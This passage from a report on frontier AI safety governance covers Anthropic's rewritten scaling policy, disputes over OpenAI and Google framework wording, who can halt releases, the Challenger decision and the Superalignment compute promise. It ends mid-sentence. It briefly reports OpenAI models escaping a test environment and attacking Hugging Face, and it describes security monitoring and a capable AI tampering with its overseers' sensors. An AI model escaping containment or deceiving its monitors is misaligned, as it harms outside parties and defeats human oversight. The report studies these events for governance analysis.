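- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must match them, and delay until it can.
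- A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so the appendix does not require a delay in that situation. Anthropic gives this same situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has also changed its starting point. It used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Conditional promises like these tend to preserve whatever companies were already doing. Two equally capable companies that copy each other's safeguards, for example, can both stay at the level where they started, whether strong or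 weak. If they start weak, one of them still has to strengthen its safeguards without waiting for the other.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a clause of this kind since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders would learn that the company had used the clause. But OpenAI judges all the other conditions itself, and "stronger than the other developer's" is a weak requirement if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

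Under METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies, a company that used the exception would have to make a more painful admission, telling its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's present policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve a decision that rests largely on comparisons with competitors. If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on such comparisons, it must also publish an analysis of the competition and describe what it did to warn the public.

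### How an expensive threshold discourages honest answers

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgement about risk.

Karnofsky considers the jailbreak protections required by ASL-3 a partial success. Building them required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public promise gave those teams a shared reason to help. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. ASL-4 was a bigger problem. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against states in that time without pausing, perhaps for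 years. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little public benefit in it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

A simple calculation shows how such pressure can work without anyone lying. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its model has a dangerous ability. Declaring this costs K, whether or not it is true. Staying silent costs D if the ability turns out to be real, counting the harm, the lawsuits and the company's own conscience. The company does better to declare when

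p > K / D.

If D is 100 and the required safeguards cost 10, the company should declare once it is more than 10% sure. If declaring forces a pause that costs 70, it should wait until it is more than 70% sure. If the evidence leaves it 40% sure, it would declare in the first case but not in the second. Version 2.2 was meant to prevent this by placing the burden of proof on the company, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still had to decide when the proof was good enough.

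The evidence on dangerous abilities often leaves room for interpretation. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to help resolve the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

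There is some reason to trust Karnofsky's statement that nobody made an unreasonable call, since he had inside knowledge and admitting to the pressure did not help the company. In May 2025 Anthropic also did what an honest reading of its rules required, bringing in ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. But Anthropic could adopt ASL-3 without stopping, so this is weak evidence of how it would have acted at a threshold that forced it to stop. Karnofsky was also arguing for a change that he had led, and people under pressure are not always good judges of how it affected them. To check his statement, someone outside the company would have to compare the evidence on each model with the decision Anthropic made.

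### The November 2026 declaration

If burdensome consequences discourage honest declarations, Anthropic should find it easier under version 3 to declare that a threshold has been crossed. It declared the threshold on automated AI research crossed within nine months.

Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic reworded the definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

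In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a share-offering document of 10 November that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Version 2.2 of its safety framework would have required at least ASL-4 security at that point. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and improve its search for jailbreaks, but does not require it to stop development.

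The declaration fits Karnofsky's account, but AI progress since February could also explain it, and so could the lawsuits a company selling shares can face if it leaves out a serious risk. The timing is also open to question, since METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

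The wording leaves another gap, because the duties towards competitors and the automatic requirement for external review apply only if a *model* crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its declaration on future models and the general pace of progress, and had said a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. So it could argue that the threshold has been met but no existing model triggers those duties. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications and had promised further reports.

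Three weeks later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause supports the company's claim that it would still consider pausing without a rule requiring it. However, no clause in version 3.4 clearly requires the pause or determines how long it lasts.

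### Whether a promise that its author can rewrite is worth anything

Anthropic defends version 3 as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for any company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply with it easily, but says this would have gone against the policy's intent.

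Part of this argument is hard to dispute, since one company's pause cannot remove the danger from another company's model. The claim that a pause would make things worse is less certain, because it assumes that Anthropic is safer than whichever company would take its place and that its competitors would not respond to the warning. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. He may be right, but every developer can use the same argument to justify carrying on.

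Critics object that the policy was supposed to hold precisely when it became inconvenient. Some say that Anthropic employees repeatedly assured them it bound the company, and that people chose careers on that understanding. They argue that if the leadership can rewrite the conditions for pausing, the company will pause only if the leadership still wants to. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Defenders reply that the early proposals openly included exceptions, and that a new kind of policy would inevitably change a great deal. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. He also doubts that any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

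Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn public attention to the danger, and admitting to high risk in a report while carrying on will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports. In their view, Anthropic could have promised more without much burden, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

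A promise can influence a company even if the company is free to rewrite it, so the critics go too far if they mean that such promises have no effect. A company that rewrites a promise loses trust, so it will keep the promise as long as losing that trust would be worse for it. This pressure led Anthropic to build stronger protection against jailbreaks than, by Karnofsky's account, it would otherwise have had, but it did not hold the company to safeguards that might have required a pause of several years. Anyone who relied on the policy to stop dangerous development therefore had much less protection than the text suggested. A company could make its promises harder to rewrite by committing to give six months' notice of any weakening, or by letting an outside body veto it.

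### A separate document for Californian law

A law can also penalise companies for breaking their safety promises. California now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines levels of risk but does not attach binding safeguards to them. California can therefore enforce only the vague promises in the compliance framework, while the detailed ones in the Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

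Anthropic says it wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to concentrate on catastrophic risks and will use other documents to cover legal requirements that differ from it. That is a reasonable way to organise paperwork, and a company that expects to revise its policy every few weeks has good reason not to risk a fine each time. Whatever the motive, an assessor has to find out which document a clause is in, and whether the law applies to that document, before relying on it. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

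### Two disputes over wording

Even a clause that a company has not changed can fail if the company also interprets it. Gallagher describes two cases from February 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated it "High" in cybersecurity ability, the first of its models to receive that rating. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at this rating, in case the model itself used its hacking skills in ways nobody intended. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but much later in the report it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently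 over long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it creates the problem described in the first question above. A safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can reliably measure will apply only when the company chooses to say the ability is present. OpenAI could solve this by treating the ability as present until it has a test that can rule it out, as Anthropic did with its thresholds in version 2.2.

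Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further evaluations had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

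If that inference is right, Google's first answer was wrong. The answer was weak in any case, because the promise depends on how much performance improves, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. Google may still have kept its promise. The passage Gallagher quotes commits Google to carrying out evaluations, not to publishing them before launch, and Google says it carried some out. Outsiders could not check this claim, so an assessor using the scoring method described earlier would have to record "no evidence" instead of "broken".

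## Finding out who inside a company can stop a release

When a safety framework's wording is open to dispute, someone inside the company decides what it means. An assessor needs to know who that is, what they stand to lose by saying no to a release, and who can overrule them.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. On paper, the safety group cannot stop a release. It can only make the leadership reject its advice, which has some force if the rejection is recorded and the board reads the record.

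An organisation chart rarely settles the matter, so it helps to ask for records as well:

| Question | Records to ask for | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the safety staff report to? | Who sets their budget, pay and promotion | An executive whose own success depends on the launch |
| What can they block? | Every recommendation to delay or change a release, with the outcome | No cases, or only cases where delay was cheap |
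| What did the company promise them, and what did they get? | Staff, money and computing time for each quarter | The promise had no unit or schedule |
| What happens to people who object? | Later careers of objectors, exit agreements | Nobody can remember an objection |

### What ethics workers said in 2022

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees worried mainly about fairness, privacy and similar harms, and they were interviewed before today's frontier companies had their safety frameworks. The interviews are still among the few first-hand accounts of how such staff try to influence a product.

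Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly to the cause but lacked authority themselves. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a serious objection would have delayed the launch. Reviews went better when they began at the design stage.

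Company metrics made this harder. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence. When ethics workers offered engineers a tool for measuring fairness, some engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and there was no good answer. Other interviewees avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make "a better product". This often worked, but it is little help when a danger does not make the product worse.

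Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships on which the work depended. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Because no procedure required anyone to raise a problem, whoever did so took a personal risk. One man who had started his company's ethics programme left because he expected to be the one who found a fault just before launch, with no protection if he reported it.

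The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Unhappy staff may have been more willing to talk, but the agreements may also have kept the worst cases out of the sample, so it is hard to say which way it is biased.

### Telling a symbolic office from a working one

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI, then dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. The council would probably have changed little had it survived. Its members were unpaid, they were to meet four times a year, and Google's researchers were free to ignore them. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, use the case to ask when an ethics office is more than a symbol. Their answer is that it needs power over other parts of the organisation, and they take three conditions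 for power from a theory of organisations published in 1971:

- The office copes with an uncertainty that matters to the rest of the organisation, such as how a new product will affect the public.
- The organisation could not easily replace it.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that closing it would quickly hold up the organisation's main business.

An assessor can ask what would have to stop by Friday if the ethics office closed on Monday. Biddle and colleagues also list more direct questions. Does any project need the office's approval? Has it ever refused? Do other units consistently obey it? Who can dismiss its members? They add that a company that advertises its ethics office owes people answers, so refusing to give them is some evidence against it, though not proof.

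An office can have power without promoting ethics, although the paper holds that any office with power is, to some degree, effective at doing so. Suppose an office is very good at reassuring regulators. It copes with an important uncertainty, nobody else can do its job, and launches would stall without its paperwork. It meets all three conditions for power but may never have made a product safer. The paper partly allows for this by describing three other ways an office can fail. It may be too small for the organisation it oversees, it may stop enforcing its principles when a deadline is near, or managers may co-opt it to cover up misconduct. The assessor should therefore also ask for an example of a product that the office changed.

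Biddle and colleagues suggest that the power to stop a release could come from pressure by customers and the public, by governments, or by people the company needs, including staff it would struggle to replace. These sources may not be equally useful. *Doing versus saying* (2024), a study of large global firms, found that social pressure was associated with designing rules for responsible AI but not with carrying them out, while competitive pressure was associated with carrying them out but not with designing them. These associations don't establish cause, but they suggest that a public outcry is more likely to lead a company to create a safety office than to give that office authority.

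OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council is a current case to test. Like Google's council, it has only an advisory role. OpenAI writes that members will advise on where useful ability ends and potential misuse begins, and that the lessons will directly inform its evaluations and safeguards. Evidence that OpenAI changed a safeguard on the council's advice, against a product team's wishes, would distinguish the council from Google's.

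### How NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle

People with real authority to stop a launch can also gradually lose their reasons for using it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in "The Challenger Launch Decision", her 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built these rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings.

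1. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one.
2. They investigated. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more rubber than this and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it. A formal review accepted the risk.
3. Several later flights came back with no damage or with damage inside the limit, which seemed to confirm the analysis. Erosion had become an expected event with a tolerance of its own.
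4. Worse damage went through the same process. On a cold launch in January 1985, gas blew past a first ring. On a flight that April, it burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches that summer and then waived it for each flight.
5. On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the joints had flown. NASA managers objected that gas had also blown past a ring in warm weather. The engineers could not prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers conferred in private, overruled them and recommended the launch. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

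Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. The procedures had misled them because each review compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted. That evening, the engineers also had to show that the flight was unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to show that it was safe.

Her account may be too kind to the managers, who were under heavy pressure to launch and made their irritation plain. But the pattern does not depend on those managers. Pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles on many flights before one destroyed Columbia in 2003, and the investigation board found that NASA was again treating a departure from the design as routine maintenance.

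A company that tests AI models can gradually lower its safety standard if each release only has to be about as safe as the last. To check for this, an assessor can list the faults the company accepted at each recent release and compare the latest ones with its first written standard.

### How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

Vaughan's engineers objected and lost, but in other companies there may be no objection at all. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a LessWrong post of November 2025, starts with a deliberately crude example in which a company must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share for certain. To a company that counts only money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so the first option costs it 10% of its value on average and the second about 20%. It prefers the gamble,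 even if every employee who knew the figures would refuse it. The post describes several ways the company could take the gamble anyway.

Selective hiring can leave a company with staff who sincerely underestimate the risk. Suppose applicants' estimates of the risk are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and their average of 10% is correct. If only those with estimates below 4% want to join or get an offer, the staff will believe, on average, that the risk is about 2%. This can happen even if no interviewer asks about the risk, because worried people may not apply.

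The company can also replace people who object. An employee who refuses to do something loses the job, and a successor does it anyway. Refusing still has some effect, since the company loses time and probably ends up with someone less skilled, but each person acting alone has good reason to comply.

The company may also divide up the information. If recognising a danger takes three facts and three teams each know a different one, nobody objects because nobody sees the danger. This can happen without anyone intending it, since teams in large organisations seldom talk to one another enough.

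The post offers these as possibilities and has no data on how much they matter. An OpenAI employee who replied to it thought selective hiring was "very real", because people worried about extinction either refuse to join or leave under stress. The employee believed most staff did not take the risk seriously, and some justified their work by saying somebody else would do it. But the employee doubted that divided information explained much, and knew of at most one person whom the company might have dismissed for acting on such worries, in complicated circumstances. The employee thought resources mattered more, and that alignment research got "a huge boost" if researchers could argue that it would improve the product or prevent an embarrassing failure. These are one person's guesses, though they agree with what the ethics workers said in 2022.

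Another commenter suggested counting how many of the people who voiced a serious disagreement still work at the company two years later. People in this industry change jobs often, so a low number may have an innocent explanation and needs to be compared with the retention rate for other employees.

Employees are harder to replace if they object together, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. They can also unite against a safety decision, or what they take to be one. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff rebelled and helped bring him back.

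### The computing power promised to Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the chips and processing time that AI research needs).

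*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that share. The team got a much smaller amount in the ordinary quarterly budget, and the leadership routinely refused its requests for more. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, puts the share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

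The wording was ambiguous, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The reported figure fits the last and weakest reading, under which OpenAI could have said in early 2024 that it was on schedule. That became much harder to say in May, when Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other and the company disbanded the team, reassigning its remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

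Leike wrote afterwards that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five sources told Kahn the compute shortage had worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, which Sutskever had joined. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over compute, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. The team's budget had depended on one person's influence, so even while the team had that budget, it was a poor guide to the company's commitment.

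Until then, outsiders had little chance of learning any of this. OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees to criticise the company or even to acknowledge the ban. Anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign it could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site *Vox* exposed the terms, Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares, and that the company was correcting its paperwork. But such a threat can work without being enforced. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares. Outsiders therefore could not assume that former employees who stayed silent were satisfied.

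Fortune (2024) reported in October that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August, and that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety work. In July 2026, as the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the company was merging safety with research under a new vice president. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

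Both sides agree that different people are now responsible for different risks. Constantin first wrote that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more, which would be divided information. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain has that overview, and what Jain can block matters more than whether a team of that name still exists.

OpenAI's conduct in summer 2026 is better evidence of who can stop a release than its organisation chart. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era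 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, with the largest planned run of that kind still on hold.

The same document sets out a rule for stopping work. When a monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, just as Thiokol's engineers needed it to be on those who wanted to launch. But "expected" is weaker than "must", and outsiders would need the log of alerts to know whether the teams comply.

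OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. The figure resembles the old promise to Superalignment only by coincidence. It is a share of a smaller total, and it goes to guarding present models, while Superalignment was meant to study future ones. Still, it is a large and continuing use of computing power. Much of the effort followed an embarrassing accident, when the OpenAI employee on LessWrong would expect safety work to find support. The decision on Astra is stronger evidence of authority, because it came from the company's own tests.

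In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this type. The effect of this requirement will depend on who can reject the documents.

### Separate reporting lines

The most common proposal is to have safety staff report to the chief executive or the board instead of to the people who launch products. A manager trying to meet a launch date can then no longer settle a dispute with safety staff by giving them an order.

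After the Challenger accident, NASA created a separate reporting line for safety by setting up an office at its headquarters. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, and the separate line had achieved little while the programme controlled the budget. The board recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. A separate reporting line can also become a formality if a company's board hears only what the chief executive passes on.

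A separate safety office may learn of problems late, which is a drawback because the ethics workers did best when they joined a project early. Merging safety with research, as OpenAI has done, could help with that, but it also puts safety staff under someone who has to deliver research progress. A company can get much of the benefit of both early involvement and independence by seating safety staff with the developers and having someone outside development decide the safety staff's pay and promotion.

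### The power to stop a release

A veto lets a named person or group hold back a product. It works best when the release cannot go ahead until they approve it. If they instead have to step in to stop the release, they must find and prove the problem before the deadline, and offend their colleagues by doing so.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that a right to intervene may do little to prevent an accident. Workers on the rig had the authority to stop any job they thought unsafe. On the day of the explosion, the crew got abnormal results from a pressure test, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. In a survey a few weeks earlier, some workers had said they feared reprisals for reporting problems.

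A veto that nobody uses is hard to interpret. Its holder may be timid, or teams may be fixing faults in advance because they expect a refusal. An assessor can tell which by checking drafts and early test results, since teams that fear a veto make changes before the review. Companies can also make a veto ineffective by appointing someone who will never use it, or by letting the leadership overrule it without giving written reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a release can be stopped there, but to know who stopped it an assessor would have to see what the safety group recommended and whether the leadership had wanted to launch.

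### Pay tied to safety

Boards can make executives' bonuses depend on safety results. Microsoft did so for cybersecurity in 2024, after serious breaches of its systems. This is attractive because leaders who ignored safety when it was someone else's job now lose money if they keep ignoring it.

Transocean's 2010 bonuses show the danger of choosing the wrong measure. A frontier AI company has no count of catastrophes to base bonuses on, so it would probably base them on completed evaluations or published reports.

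Delaying the reward is more promising. British banking rules introduced in 2015 let banks reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years if misconduct or a failure of risk management comes to light. A board could hold back part of an executive's pay on similar terms, though this would do little to prevent a harm that might bankrupt the company anyway. The board should also look at how safety staff are paid. If much of their pay is in company shares, every delayed launch may cost them money. A fixed salary may keep their judgement clearer than any safety bonus.

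### Protected ways to object

A reporting channel lets staff raise a danger without going through their manager. The best-known success is in American aviation, where pilots and others have been able to send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976. NASA removes their names and has no power over a pilot's licence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The scheme has collected around two million reports. It works largely because NASA cannot punish the people who report and is not responsible for getting flights out.

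An AI company's reporting channel may have neither feature. It exists only for show when reports go back to the manager they are about, when nobody answers them, or when the company treats a falling number of reports as a sign of safety. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one can make the channel useless. Assessors should read the agreements first, then ask what happened to the last ten reports and the people who made them. Legal protection for whistleblowers also matters, particularly when the complaint is about the chief executive.

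### Trusts and foundations

The remaining remedy is to give control of the board to people who do not profit from the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation are the main examples.

Anthropic designed its trust in 2023 so that trustees with no financial stake would eventually elect a majority of the directors. It also disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The special shares that the founders received before the company went public give them power too, so an assessor has to find out who prevails if the founders and the trustees disagree. The trustees' power is also indirect, since choosing directors is a slow way to influence an imminent release.

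OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation in an October 2025 restructuring. It kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated these terms, which also require the company's directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would usually be overruling their own decisions.

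OpenAI's history is the best evidence of how well such structures work under pressure. The board that dismissed Altman had full legal authority, yet it backed down within days. According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, Altman's allies have since filled the board, and an independent inquiry into the allegations behind the dismissal produced no written report.

An earlier episode shows that a contract can cancel a founding promise. OpenAI's charter said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of Microsoft's 2019 investment. Amodei, then at OpenAI, had put that promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman had agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. According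 to that account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this. The charter still contained the promise, so anyone who read only the charter would have thought it was intact. A review of a trust or foundation should therefore include the company's contracts with its largest investors and suppliers, and any time the trustees or directors refused something management wanted.

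## Judging whether a research programme works on its stated problem

A safety team can have money, staff and a veto and still study the wrong problem. Outsiders find this harder to detect in research than in production, because it may take decades to learn whether a research programme was worth doing. Until then, funders rely on papers, prototypes and the opinions of other researchers, who are often the only people able to judge the work and may have built their careers on the same approach.

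Feedback is even poorer in research on the safety of future AI, because the failures it is meant to prevent involve systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers can easily check whether a new model solves more programming problems than the last one, but they cannot yet test whether a method would control an AI far more able than its overseers. Goal displacement is especially likely here, because people who want to see progress tend to move to questions where progress is visible.

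### The streetlight argument

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most alignment research has come to resemble a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He attributes this mainly to which researchers stay in the field, and illustrates it with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, a method in which two AIs argue so that a human judge can spot their errors. He gets small results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something, but very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

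A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose funders support 100 researchers, half on a hard central problem and half on an easier neighbouring one, and renew only those who have a result after a year. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second succeed, 5 and 40 researchers remain. If newcomers then fill the empty places in the same proportions as the survivors, a second round at the same success rates leaves about one person on the central problem and 71 on the easier one, even though every renewal rewarded a real result.

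Wentworth's explanation is partly selection, but he also thinks that researchers flinch from hard problems. Someone studying Alice's problem may notice that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonder how to manage without trustworthy sensors. Seeing no way to begin, the researcher returns to an easier version and justifies this afterwards. Companies add another selection effect. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first and also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt whichever respected theory of safety is easiest to reconcile with racing.

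His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see how to approach the hard problems, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

The selection model shows that a field will drift towards easy problems, but Wentworth accepts that they could turn out to be the right ones. He assumes they are not, and links to other posts for the argument. One is by Nate Soares, who expects an AI's abilities to start generalising very widely at some point while its alignment fails to keep up, and who thinks current research proposals neglect this problem.

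The strongest reply in the comments came from Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who compared alignment with research on AI capabilities. For years, some language experts dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching without real understanding. The networks proved to be the right approach, though few people could have proved it at the time. Gao also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing to general AI, yet the field moves alarmingly fast. Much of a field's work can therefore be poor without the field having failed.

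Wentworth answered that the problem in alignment is that the poor work gets the most attention. Gao replied that this had been true of capabilities research too, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how models improve with size. The two nearly agreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Wentworth thought it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He thought several other popular lines of work, including debate, were basically useless for controlling AI much smarter than people.

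A later reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because working on a problem nobody can make progress on is a poor use of effort. Another commenter complained that critics like Wentworth repeat their general objection without engaging with particular papers, even though many researchers will change direction when someone does.

Gao's comparison is a good reason not to write off a whole field, but it is less reassuring about any one project. Capabilities research could succeed while wasting most of its effort because a successful model was easy to recognise and people quickly copied it. Alignment has no equally clear signal of success. Wentworth's criterion is more useful to an assessor than his verdict on the field. He asks whether a result would still matter once other parts of the problem had been solved in ways nobody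 can predict today.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

In the summer of 2026, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, made the more serious accusation that work labelled as alignment had helped the leading companies build more powerful AI (Ngo, 2026, *What just happened?*). He calls the general pattern, in which people tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, "pessimization".

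His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers:

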